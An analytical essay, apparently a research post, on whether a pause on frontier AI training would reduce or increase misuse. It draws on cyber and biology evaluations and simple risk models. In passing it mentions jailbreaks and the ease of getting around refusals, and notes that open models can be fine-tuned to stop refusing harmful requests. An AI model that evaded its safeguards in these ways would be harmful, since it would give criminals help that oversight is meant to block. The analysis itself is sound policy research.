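People who want less misuse have more direct tools than a training pause. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (2023) sorts them by where they act in a "Misuse Chain", in which someone gains the means to misuse AI, the misuse causes harm, and society responds. At the first stage, developers can change what models they produce, who gets access to them and what customers may use them for. Later measures limit the damage or deal with it afterwards. A training-only pause acts only at the first stage, and only on models that do not exist yet. A bank that delays suspicious transfers acts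 later in the chain and can do so with or without a pause. Rejecting a pause because it does nothing about existing fraud would be as odd as rejecting the bank's measure because it does nothing about misaligned AI.

Critics could reply that talk of a pause distracts people from fraud. TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* makes a similar complaint, that the more Silicon Valley discusses hypothetical superintelligence, the easier it becomes to overlook how AI already hurts people. This is a better argument because it claims that the pause debate has an effect. If a government neglected fraud because it was busy with a pause, the resulting fraud would be part of E. But critics would have to show that the neglect happened and that the pause caused it.

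Ignoring the coverage gap may also do political damage. One commenter on *AI pause the case for ASAP* worries that if a pause does little to reduce immediate risk, opponents will point this out, probably rightly, and might make a future pause less likely. The commenter is about 50-50 on whether an early pause makes a later one more or less likely. This seems a good reason for supporters to say in advance that a training-only pause will not reduce today's fraud. If they promise that it will, people may judge the pause a failure when it doesn't.

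Another error is to leave out successors, which amounts to setting S to zero. Ulanoff wanted more training because better models would understand people better and get their facts right. That may well be true, but a model that understands people better can also write a more convincing scam. PYMNTS quotes Maya Mikhailov, who runs the AI company Savvi AI, as saying that most business customers don't use the most advanced models. If the same is true of criminals, S may be small over a single year. Estimating S requires evidence about what new models let criminals do, and a critic can't just assume that it is zero.

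Critics can also compare the pause with the wrong alternative. Harm during a pause counts against it only if continued training would have avoided that harm. A year of paused training in which people use AI for fraud is worse than a year in which nobody has AI to use for fraud, but neither pausing training nor continuing it would produce the second. Bostrom makes a similar point against people who want to halt AI when he writes that we are choosing between different risky trajectories, not between a risk-free baseline and a risky AI venture. He is right, and his point also applies to critics of a pause.

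It is more reasonable to compare a training-only pause with an earlier or wider one, such as a pause that also withdraws dangerous models. If a wider pause in the invented example also prevented half of the existing misuse and had no other effects, its benefit would be 40 instead of 35. That would be a reason to prefer the wider pause if it were available, but it wouldn't make the narrower one worse than no pause.

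### Where supporters miscount

Supporters can get the baseline wrong too. The easiest mistake is to take credit for preventing successors that someone else would build anyway.

NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026) suggests how soon a rival might build them. David Bellamy, a research scientist at the Institute of Foundation Models, which has backing from the United Arab Emirates and develops open-source AI tools, estimates that its model is about six months behind OpenAI's and Anthropic's best. Suppose the leading companies pause for a year, a rival six months behind does not, and harm depends on whether a model of a certain strength exists, not on who built it. The rival then reaches the level of the missing successors halfway through the year. If harm builds up evenly over the year, the pause prevents only half as much of it, so in the invented example A falls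 from 30 to 15 and S from 5 to 2.5. With no extra misuse, the benefit is 17.5 instead of 35. It could be lower still if the rival had weaker safeguards or published its weights.

Bellamy himself had the opposite worry, that an industry-wide freeze would keep his institute six months behind and let the companies with the strongest models dominate the market. Other critics fear that rivals, especially in China, would race ahead during a pause. Both fears are reasonable, but they concern different pauses, since a company held back by a pause can't also use it to catch up. Supporters should likewise count only the successors to models from companies that would really stop. NPR reports that former US national security adviser Susan Rice has proposed a negotiated freeze with China on training and releasing new models. That would let supporters count many more successors than a pause by one American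 company would.

Many people doubt we would get such an agreement. In TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*, security company owner John Strand says that slowing down works only if each side believes the other will slow down too. Bostrom thinks a leading developer could use its lead to take extra precautions, but this kind of pause ends once a competitor catches up, and he estimates that current leads are only a few months.

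Rivals might also catch up faster than the current gap suggests. Rodriguez says a month's pause at OpenAI today would put its competitors about a month ahead. But a competitor with AI that could do all of its research might do several months' work in that month.

A pause by the leading companies would probably prevent some of their rivals' progress too, although critics sometimes assume that rivals would continue at full speed. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that slowing down American companies would also slow down Chinese ones, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to distil from and worse algorithms and models to steal. Some but not all of the successors should therefore be counted as prevented, and nobody knows the right fraction with any confidence.

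Supporters can also overestimate how fast AI would have advanced without the pause. Chris Selland, a lecturer in entrepreneurship whom PYMNTS interviewed, expects companies to slow down anyway, because advancing faster than the market can absorb new models makes no economic sense. I am not convinced, since competition gives companies a strong reason to move faster than that. But if he is right, some of what a pause seems to prevent would not have happened anyway. TechRadar noted in September 2026 that none of the companies supporting Amodei's proposal had publicly identified a model it intended to delay. A supporter who can't name a delayed model, or at least explain why one would be delayed, has little basis for claiming any A or S.

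Even a real halt may cause less delay than its length suggests. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, considers a company that delays a pretraining run by six weeks but continues its other research. In his group's model, this delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Anthropic's 14-day waiting period, if kept up throughout the period of rapid progress, would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks in the same model. These are uncertain forecasts from a single model, but counting a six-week pretraining delay as six weeks of avoided harm is probably a large overestimate.

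The last error is to treat postponed harm as prevented harm. In the invented example, the benefit of 35 is the reduction in harm during one year, and it doesn't measure what happens when training resumes.

Suppose the successor would be in use for three years and add 5 units of misuse in each. A one-year pause delays these 15 units by a year. In the first year, S is 5, but over all four years the pause prevents no successor misuse unless something changes in the meantime. If banks and software companies use the extra year to improve their defences, the successor might cause only 4 units a year, and the pause would permanently prevent 3 units.

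The same applies to misalignment. Suppose the 30 units of misalignment harm that the pause avoids come from introducing the successor, and safety research during the pause reduces them to 20. The pause then prevents 10 units and postpones the other 20. Together with the 3 units from misuse, its lasting benefit is 13 units. That is still a lot, but much less than 35, and nearly all of it depends on what people do during the pause.

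Postponing harm has some value, because people who would have been harmed this year are safe for another year and governments have longer to change course. How long the postponement would last is also uncertain. Katja Grace, who wants to stop dangerous AI soon, thinks there is little risk that a halt would last extremely long. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), she argues that people are unlikely to forget about AI if it is so great. By contrast, *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (2026), by the LessWrong writer wolajacy, argues that a pause would probably scare off investors and cause an "AI winter", in which progress depends on the slow improvement of chips. wolajacy counts this against pausing, because it would also delay or prevent the benefits of superintelligence. But an AI winter would also mean that a short pause postponed the harm from successors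 for much longer than the pause itself. People who agree with Grace should count more of that harm as merely postponed.

### When existing misuse does not cancel

Existing misuse drops out of the formula only under two assumptions. The first is that we compare the same calendar period with and without the pause.

It is easy to break this rule by accident. Suppose the next model is due in six months, a one-year pause would delay it to eighteen months from now, and existing misuse runs at 10 units a year. Criminals do not stop using old models on the day a new one comes out. If they would have continued as before, existing misuse over the full eighteen months is 15 units with or without the pause. Counting only the misuse before the next model arrives gives 5 units without a pause and 15 with one, so the pause appears to triple misuse, but only because the two totals cover different lengths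 of time.

The second assumption is that successors would not have reduced misuse of existing models. They might have done so by helping defenders, for example by fixing software flaws that criminals exploit. A company might also have retired an old model with weak safeguards once it had a better one to sell. If the successor in the invented example would have reduced misuse of existing models from 10 to 7, then the pause causes 3 of the 10 units that occur during it. Those 3 units belong in E, and the benefit falls from 35 to 32.

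Counting the harm done by criminals who would have switched to the successor takes similar care. Imagine a fraudster who would have stolen $4 million with the successor but stays with the old model during the pause and steals $3 million. The pause has prevented $4 million of successor misuse and caused $3 million of extra misuse of the old model, so it has saved the victims $1 million. Supporters who report only the $4 million and critics who report only the $3 million are both exaggerating.

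Bostrom's list of ways a pause could backfire includes the exception to the second assumption. He writes that a pause prolongs the world's exposure to dangers from existing levels of AI, "which more advanced AI could have helped mitigate". The objection depends on that last clause, because if more advanced AI would not have reduced those dangers, the world would have faced them over the same period without a pause. If it would have reduced them, the pause causes some extra misuse, and we have to ask how much.

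## Ways a training pause could make misuse worse

Bostrom gives the exposure point one sentence in a list of fourteen ways a pause could backfire. It deserves more attention, because it is the most general reason a pause would cause misuse and not just fail to reduce it. A pause might also make misuse worse in narrower ways, by making existing models cheaper to use, leading people to get more out of them, letting developers outside the pause catch up, or giving attackers longer to study models that no longer change. For each, we need to ask whether the harm would have happened over the same period if training had continued.

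### Longer exposure to existing dangers

In earlier work, Bostrom distinguished *state risk*, which builds up for as long as a situation lasts, from *step risk*, which comes from moving to a new situation. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* gives asteroids as an example of state risk, because one of a certain size is more likely to hit Earth by 2030 than by 2029. AI is perhaps the clearest example of a step risk, since the danger begins when a powerful and possibly misaligned system arrives. Postponing a step is neither good nor bad in itself, but it makes sense if the delay makes the step safer.

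Misuse of deployed models is a state risk, which means it builds up for as long as the situation lasts. Every month in which criminals can use the models brings another chance of a serious attack. Introducing a much more capable successor is a step risk, which comes from the change itself. A pause is meant to make that step safer, but it also keeps the world in its present state for longer, which allows more chances for a serious attack with existing models.

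Suppose, for illustration, that existing models create a 0.1% chance each year that someone uses them to cause a catastrophe. Over a two-year pause, the chance is 1 − 0.999², or about 0.2%. If safety research during the pause lowers the next model's catastrophe risk from 5% to 4%, the pause removes 1 percentage point of risk and adds at most 0.2. If the research lowers it only to 4.9%, the pause removes just 0.1 points and could do slightly more harm than good.

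The 0.2 points count in full only if the successor would have ended the hazard as soon as it arrived. Other assumptions give smaller numbers, and some give negative ones:

| What the successor would have done to the yearly hazard of 0.1% | Misuse risk that the pause adds over its two years |
|---|---|
| Ended it at once | 0.2 points |
| Ended it after one year | 0.1 points |
| Halved it at once | 0.1 points |
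| Left it unchanged | 0 |
| Doubled it at once | −0.2 points |

If the successor takes a year to end the hazard, the hazard also continues for a year after the pause ends and the successor arrives, which adds another 0.1 points.

In the same sentence, Bostrom also mentions risks unrelated to AI, such as natural pandemics, which more advanced AI might help prevent. These risks are also a downside of delay, but they are not misuse.

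#### How much exposure should shorten a pause

In a footnote, Bostrom summarises a 2021 model by Binder in which waiting is worthwhile as long as the yearly percentage growth in the chance of a safe transition exceeds the yearly background hazard. If that chance is 95% and the hazard is 0.1% a year, another year of waiting has to raise the chance by only about 0.1 percentage points. If the hazard is 2% a year, the required increase is 1.9 points. The model is based on the assumption that a safe transition ends the background hazard, which is the most favourable one for the exposure argument.

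Bostrom's own basic timing model gives the wait that maximises the life expectancy of people alive today:

*t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]*

Here p is the chance that superintelligence would kill everyone if someone launched it now, and r is the rate at which safety work lowers that chance. The yearly death rate is m₀ before superintelligence and m₁ after a successful launch. Bostrom sets m₀ at 2.5% and m₁ at about 0.07%.

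We can add the invented misuse hazard to this model by raising m₀ from 2.5% to 2.6%. The increase is large, equivalent to about eight million extra deaths a year. It shortens the best wait by about four months if safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year, and by about three weeks if safety work halves the risk every year.

A four-month reduction matters more when the wait is short. With safety progress of 10% a year and an initial risk of 20%, the best wait falls from about eight months to about four. With an initial risk of 50%, it falls from 9.4 years to 9.1. The exposure argument is therefore a minor objection to a pause that prevents a large risk, though it is a serious one if the pause was barely worthwhile anyway.

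Bostrom considers a much worse case in a more detailed model, where safety work progresses fastest soon after a dangerous system becomes available. He suggests that systems just short of human-level general intelligence might spread the ability to make bioweapons, enable vast swarms of autonomous drones or help to trigger a major war. He then doubles the annual death rate to 5%, which would mean roughly 200 million extra deaths a year. This shortens the best pauses, most of which were already short in this model, but he calls the effect "fairly modest" and notes that a greater rise in danger would have a greater effect.

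Nobody knows the real hazard from existing models. *Superintelligence 27*, a discussion of Bostrom's 2014 book, reports that he judged the state risks of the world before advanced AI to be low compared with the step risk from AI. But he made that judgment before criminals had chatbots. By late 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had found a model that could complete cyber tasks that typically require more than ten years of human experience. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also found that models exceeded its expert baseline on open-ended questions in chemistry and biology by up to 60%. These results make it hard to dismiss 0.1% a year as too high, but they don't show how often people will attempt a catastrophe or succeed.

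#### Would more advanced AI have helped?

The exposure argument depends on successors reducing the danger. *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* (2026) disputes this for the most extreme kind of misuse, an engineered disease that kills everyone. Its main argument is that AI speeds up biology as a whole. Today even a leading scientist couldn't make such a disease, because humanity lacks the knowledge. If AI packs a century of research into a decade, a malicious scientist may have that knowledge by 2036, even if every AI model refuses to help with weapons. According to the essay, current refusals are also easy to get around, and at least one of the leading developer's competitors will probably fail to secure its model.

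On this view, the danger falls again only once AI is powerful enough to shut down all dangerous research, which would require enormous control over what people do. Racing through the dangerous stage would therefore minimize the period of exposure. But a race leaves little time to solve alignment, so it raises the step risk while lowering the state risk.

One commenter replies that the essay assumes AI will accelerate biology without accelerating the means of managing it. The commenter cites Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that can find many hidden software flaws and exploit or fix them. If defenders get it even slightly earlier than attackers, they can fix the flaws first. Another commenter points out that people can steer AI toward defensive work, such as watching for the ingredients of biological weapons.

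Both sides can be right, because defence works differently in different fields. Once a company fixes a software flaw, every customer who installs the update is safe from it. In reply to the Mythos example, another commenter argues that defence has the advantage in most of cybersecurity, but that nobody knows whether it does in biology. In his paper, Bostrom expects medical breakthroughs from near-human-level AI to save few lives quickly, because many must go through long clinical trials and then reach billions of people. A vaccine against an engineered disease could face similar delays, which is another reason to doubt that defence has the advantage in biology.

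Existing models can also do some of the defensive work, and software companies can keep using them to find and fix flaws during a training-only pause. The pause delays only the extra protection a better model would have provided, which could be valuable but is much less than all the protection AI can provide.

Other replies to Bostrom's paper do not address exposure. Häggström's *Full speed ahead!* objects that Bostrom counts only people alive today and never asks whether humanity consents to the gamble. It suggests that at least a solid majority of the world's population should agree first. This is a strong objection to using life expectancy to decide when to build superintelligence, but someone who accepts it can still worry about two more years of misuse.

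So far the hazard from existing models has stayed constant during the pause. It might instead grow, for the following reasons.

### Computing power freed from training

A company that halts a training run can use the idle chips to run its existing models. If it had been using 40% of its computing power for training and 60% to serve customers, moving all of it to customers would increase the computing power available to them by two-thirds. The company might cut prices or raise usage limits to attract enough demand to use the added capacity, and some of that demand would come from criminals.

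If criminals then used existing models 20% more and the harm rose in proportion, harm from those models in the earlier invented example would rise from 10 units to 12. Total harm from misuse would still fall, because the pause would add 2 units but avoid 5 by preventing successors.

A 20% rise seems high for ordinary fraud. A chatbot can already write a scam email of a few hundred words for less than a cent. Fraudsters still have to find victims and move the stolen money without getting caught, and cheaper AI makes that only somewhat easier. Cheaper computing matters more for crimes that need a lot of it, such as having hundreds of AI agents spend days searching for software flaws.

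The company may not use all its chips to serve customers either. Its researchers can use some for experiments that the pause allows, including safety research, and it can buy fewer new chips if it doesn't expect to train a new model soon. To know how much computing power would go to customers, we would need to see what companies did during a real halt, and there is little public evidence on this.

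AI also gets cheaper without a pause. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that the open models (those with published weights) AISI tested in 2026 were much cheaper to run than the closed models they matched. Such price cuts happened while frontier training continued, so a pause is responsible only for any drop in price beyond what would have happened anyway.

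A pause might slow the fall in AI prices. New training runs produce small, efficient models, as well as stronger models to distill into smaller ones. If the strongest models stop improving, the cheap models distilled from them also improve more slowly. But a pause also frees computing power, which pushes prices down, and it's unclear which effect is bigger.

Cheaper hardware is a more serious problem in a long pause. Bostrom describes an extreme case in which a pause lasts until dangerous models can run on consumer-grade hardware, where nobody can govern them. People could then misuse powerful AI at home without going through any company's filters. *Mitigating pause failures*, by the campaign group PauseAI, proposes pausing relevant improvements in computing as well. This would slow the growth of home computing power, but it would require a much wider pause than one on training. Hardware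 would also improve without a pause, so the pause would add only the misuse that wouldn't have happened if people had both better hardware and newer models.

### Getting more out of the same models

Tools, scaffolding and extra computation can make a fixed model more useful, and people can run many copies of it at once. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents cooperated in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. A single chatbot answering one question could not have carried out that attack.

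Extra attempts help most when a computer can check the result. Suppose a model writes a working attack on a certain program in 5% of its attempts, and the attacker can test each one automatically. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 50 is about 92% (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). Real attempts aren't fully independent, because a model that lacks a necessary idea may fail all 50 times. Still, someone with a large budget can succeed with a fixed model more often than its single-attempt success rate suggests.

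Estimates from before 2025 are mostly of historical interest here because they predate much of the recent progress in models that reason at length and agents that work for hours. Bengio and colleagues more recently attributed a larger role to these methods, but they don't give a single figure for how much more capable a frozen model would become over a year. The figure would also differ between tasks, since better tools may greatly improve a search for software flaws but add almost nothing to a scam email.

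The software used to run a model also affects how well it performs. *How far behind are open models?* notes that bugs at the companies that host open models can lower the models' test scores, even though the weights are the same. Fixing such bugs during a pause would give users better results without any training.

A pause on training at frontier companies would not end fine-tuning, which is also a form of training. Anyone with enough technical skill can fine-tune an open-weight model on a modest scale, and a ban would be hard to enforce. A criminal could train such a model on examples of successful scams or train it to stop refusing harmful requests.

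Even without a pause, companies would keep improving their tools and criminals could keep fine-tuning open models. A pause adds to misuse only if it makes people do more of this work, for instance because researchers who would have trained the next model build tools for the current one instead. If 100 engineers would have built tools without a pause and 150 do so during one, only what the additional 50 achieve is due to the pause.

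Work on tools during a pause would have to be very productive to make misuse worse overall. Without the pause, criminals would eventually have had good tools and a better model, which could lead to more misuse than excellent tools and an old model.

Better tools could weaken the case for a pause more through misalignment than through misuse. If they let an existing model act on its own for longer, they create some of the dangers that a successor model would. The pause then prevents less misalignment harm than its supporters expected, in addition to any misuse it causes. To limit this, a pause would have to restrict large increases in what existing models can do, whether or not those increases involve training.

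### Developers outside the pause catch up

A pause on the leading companies might also help attackers. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, argued in August that a pause would end defenders' technological lead and eventually let attackers catch up. This concern is greatest for open-weight models, whose safeguards are easy to remove. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, British and American government testers found that the safeguards of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did not block exploit development or offensive cyber operations.

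#### How far behind open models are

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The estimate uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The average gap was 8 points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's earlier estimate was three months and 7 points.

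Some estimates show a wider gap for cyberattacks, which matter more here than general ability. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* finds that two open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, perform about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a later estimate, from October 2026, that puts the best open model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind on cyber capabilities. The two organisations use different tests, so these figures don't show that the gap has widened again.

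Such estimates may make open models look closer to the frontier than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compares public tests with private ones, whose questions developers can't easily train on, and concludes that the real gap is almost twice as large as public tests suggest. If that correction applied to a measured gap of four months, the real gap would be nearly eight. The hosting bugs, by contrast, make open models seem weaker than they are. Kimi K3 was the strongest open model the government testers had seen on offensive cyber tasks, but it was still far behind the leading American models.

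With a gap of four to eight months, open models will probably match today's frontier within a year, whether or not there is a pause. Figueiredo (2026), in *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*, reported in June that open models could soon have cyber capabilities similar to those of Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Cyber. Andrew Strait, a senior AISI official, thought they might be only five to seven months behind. If a pause had begun in July and criminals had downloaded a model as strong as Mythos in December, we couldn't blame the pause, because open models were already catching up without one.

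#### What a pause changes

To separate the catching up that a pause causes from what would happen anyway, suppose the best open model is six months behind the best closed model, and the leading companies pause for a year. We can measure capability in months of normal frontier progress, with today's frontier at 0.

| Situation | Best closed model | Best open model |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 0 | −6 |
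| After a year without a pause | 12 | 6 |
| After a year's pause, if open developers can only copy the frontier | 0 | 0 |
| After a year's pause, if open developers advance at their usual speed | 0 | 6 |

During the pause, the gap between open models and the leading companies' models closes because the leading companies stop, not because open developers go faster. The open model is therefore never stronger with the pause than without it, and attackers who use open models end the year with no more capability than they would have had anyway.

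A pause may change the defenders' head start. Without a pause, software companies can use each new closed model to find flaws about six months before attackers get an equally strong open model. If open developers can only copy the frontier, a pause barely affects this head start. Defenders already have today's strongest models when the pause begins, so they still get about six months to fix the flaws these models can find. They then get more time, because attackers do not move on to anything stronger.

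Defenders still lose an advantage during a pause, because programmers keep writing new software. Without a pause, defenders could check new code with a better model than attackers have. Once the open model catches up during a pause, both sides examine the code with equally strong models, and an attacker needs to find only one flaw that the defenders missed.

The outcome is worse if open developers advance on their own. After six months, their models overtake the paused ones, and attackers and defenders get each improvement on the same day. If the leading companies had continued, they could have given defenders early access to a similarly capable model. Losing that early access could cause serious extra misuse, even though attackers never get a stronger model than they would have had without the pause.

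Much therefore depends on whether open developers can advance without frontier models to copy. The Decoder's headline on Kimi K3 suggests that distillation may explain why the model is so far behind on cyberattacks. If open developers depend heavily on the outputs of American models, a halt at the frontier would slow them too. But developers that can build a model a few months behind the frontier clearly have considerable skill of their own, so they would probably keep improving, though more slowly.

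A pause can also speed up the developers outside it. Chips and researchers might move to them, as Belrose warned in *AI pause will likely backfire*. Bostrom adds that work might shift towards less scrupulous actors and less cooperative states. If this lets open developers make fourteen months of normal progress instead of twelve during the year in the example, attackers will have a model two months ahead of the one they would otherwise have had. The pause caused those two extra months, so they count in full against it, unlike the progress that was coming anyway.

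An exemption for national security could have a similar effect. Bostrom suggests it would push AI work from civilian companies into the military, where he expects more emphasis on destructive uses and less openness. Whether this counts as misuse depends on how the military uses its models, but closing the exemption would be better than ignoring the problem.

A wider pause is the best remedy for all these effects. If open-weight developers and other countries join, attackers gain no new models and defenders lose little. The Cato Institute's concern is much more serious if only one or two companies stop.

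### More time to study an unchanged model

Attackers look for jailbreaks, which are ways of phrasing a request so that a model ignores its safeguards. *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* notes that a developer has to close every gap because an attacker needs to find only one. If a pause leads a company to keep a model for eighteen months instead of replacing it after six, attackers get another year to find a gap. They can also build up tools and instructions that work reliably with that model.

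Attackers could plausibly do more harm when a model stays in service for longer, but direct evidence of this is hard to find. A training-only pause can still let the company retrain the model to refuse more reliably, and the company can add filters or ban customers who abuse it. Defenders can also use the extra time to find and fix weaknesses. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes tests with the same purpose.

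The argument hardly applies to models whose weights are public, because anyone can keep a copy and study it for years, whatever happens to frontier training. For models on a company's own servers, the argument depends on whether the successor would have replaced the old model and had better safeguards. If the company had kept both in service, attackers could have continued studying the old one. They could also have exploited any new weaknesses in the successor.

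It would be a useful test if a company paused training but kept improving its safeguards. If there were more successful jailbreaks of its models than of similar models that were replaced on schedule, the extra time probably helped attackers more than defenders.

### Which causes could outweigh the gain on misalignment

Of the ways a pause could make misuse worse, the one with the best evidence is that developers outside the pause would catch up. Epoch AI and AISI have both measured how far open models lag behind the leading ones, and a pause by only the leading companies would likely shrink defenders' head start. It is uncertain how quickly other developers would improve without new frontier models to copy.

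Longer exposure ranks second. The reasoning is sound, but it applies only where better AI would have reduced misuse. The case for that is reasonable in cybersecurity and much weaker in biology. Better tools rank third. People can clearly get more out of existing models, but we have little evidence that a pause would make them do much more of it. The economic mechanism for freed computing power is plausible, but almost no measurements support it. Longer study of unchanged models is the weakest of the five, since the company can keep changing its safeguards.

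Few of these effects could cancel the whole benefit of a pause. In the earlier example, canceling it would take 35 units of extra misuse, while existing misuse totaled only 10. Cheaper computing would have to make misuse of existing models four and a half times as harmful, which is hard to believe for crimes that already cost little to commit.

The added harm from longer exposure to existing models has an upper limit if the hazard doesn't grow. A successor can't remove more misuse than already exists, so a pause that delays the successor can't cause more than 10 units of harm this way in that year. Longer exposure alone can outweigh the gain on misalignment only if existing models pose a greater danger during the pause than the misalignment it prevents.

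If the misuse hazard is 0.1% a year, a two-year pause has to lower the risk from misalignment by only 0.2 percentage points to make up for the added misuse risk. Someone who puts the misalignment risk at 10% need only believe that two years of research would lower it to 9.8%. But someone who puts the misuse hazard at 1% a year and expects the research to lower the misalignment risk by only half a percentage point has good reason to oppose the pause, provided successor models would end most of the misuse soon after they arrive.

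Developers outside the pause could do more damage, because they could both reduce its benefits and increase misuse. If they build the successors themselves, the pause prevents less misalignment and less successor misuse. If defenders also lose their early access to stronger models, extra misuse rises. In the earlier case of a year's pause with a rival six months behind, the benefit fell from 35 units to 17.5 before counting any extra misuse. Another 17.5 units of harm from extra misuse would cancel the remaining benefit, and less would be enough if the pause also sped up the rival. A late pause that covers only a few companies could plausibly fail this way.

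## The misuse that more capable successors would have added

A training-only pause may prevent some misuse, although its usual defence is that it reduces misalignment and leaves misuse where it was. The pause keeps criminals from using models that nobody has built yet, and S in the accounting formula is the harm this avoids. S was 5 units a year in the invented example, which gave no reason to think real successors would add any misuse. Whether they would depends on what new models let people do that older ones did not, and on whether criminals would have been able to use them that way.

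### How fast hacking ability has grown

The best evidence comes from cybersecurity, where testers can give successive models the same task. AISI built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones" for this purpose. The goal is to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. An attack takes 32 steps, from scouting the network to taking it over completely, and AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* estimates that a human would need about 20 hours. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the model has to steal login details, move between machines and figure out how unfamiliar programs work. The steps are grouped into nine milestones, so testers can also measure how far a failed attack got. A model can use standard hacking tools and up to 100 million tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write.

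| Model | Complete attacks | Average steps completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | Not given |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | Not given |

Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, and Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. In about two months, the best result went from completing half of the attack to occasionally completing all of it.

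The last two rows come from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which also covers a later checkpoint of Mythos Preview (a version saved later in its development). The rise from three successes to six could easily be luck. If the two checkpoints were equally good, nine successes in twenty attempts would split at least this unevenly about 37% of the time. But the newer checkpoint also completed "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on an industrial control system that the first checkpoint never completed, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI concludes that notable jumps in capability don't always require a new model release. This is another reason for a pause to cover further training of existing models.

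AISI also estimates the length of the longest hacking tasks that models can complete at least 80% of the time, measured in the hours a human expert would need. In November 2025, it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends. Over a year, the length would grow about threefold at the slower rate and sixfold at the faster one. These figures are rough because only six of the test tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and AISI says its curve is not a prediction.

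OpenAI's classifications changed quickly too. Under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, OpenAI rates a model "High" in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), published on 5 February, describes the first model it treated as High, a precaution it took because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold. In August, OpenAI still rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High but could not rule out the next level, "Critical", for its coming model Astra. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was Critical. A model can reach that level by finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help.

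A new risk label doesn't show how much more dangerous a model is than its predecessor. GPT-5.3-Codex did no better than its predecessor on one set of professional hacking challenges and scored 90%, up from 87%, on a test of flaws in web applications. That was enough to meet OpenAI's threshold because the predecessor had fallen just short on consistency. The step to Astra looks much larger. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real systems, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra also scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that this score may be inflated. On one task, Astra failed to exploit the intended flaw, then recalled a different published flaw and used that.

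None of these tests measures the number of victims. AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders, the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms, and the attacker starts with access to the network. AISI therefore can't say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. OpenAI gave a similar warning in February, when it called excellent results on its three hacking tests "necessary but not sufficient" for a High rating.

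Astra solved about two and a half times as many challenges as its predecessor, but releasing it wouldn't necessarily multiply break-ins by the same factor. A gang that already breaks into badly protected small businesses might gain little from a better model because it doesn't need one, while a gang that has tried and failed to get into a bank might gain a great deal. Based on the tests, successors would probably add some misuse in cybersecurity, but we can't put a number on S.

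### Why biology looks different

The evidence in biology is weaker, even though researchers have tested people in a real laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 153 people with little or no laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt tasks modeled on the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, with the models' safety classifiers switched off, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI models.

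The main outcome was whether someone completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%), which was not a significant difference. People with AI did somewhat better at growing cells (69% succeeded, against 55%) and got further in 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. But both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, probably because some laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching.

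The trial can't rule out a substantial effect, because so few people finished. The researchers had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, given the success rate of the group without AI. They later pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues also warn against treating their result as a worst case, since models and people's skill at using them keep improving.

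Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports a more worrying result from AISI, which found that non-experts using AI were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus as those using only the internet. This is consistent with the trial, because someone can have a good plan and still ruin the cells.

Both studies compare having AI with not having it. Estimating S would require comparing people using a new model with people using the previous one, which neither study did. Participants in the trial received new models as companies released them, so its results can't be used to separate the effects of different generations.

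OpenAI's tests of Astra compare model generations, but they test the model alone. The company rates Astra High in biology, which means it might meaningfully help novices create known severe threats. It did not rate Astra Critical, the level for models that could help experts develop highly dangerous new threats or could carry out the whole process without human intervention. Astra scored below the threshold on all four of the company's current tests for that level. On a test of predicting which altered virus shells would assemble properly, it scored 0.528, nearly the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 0.529.

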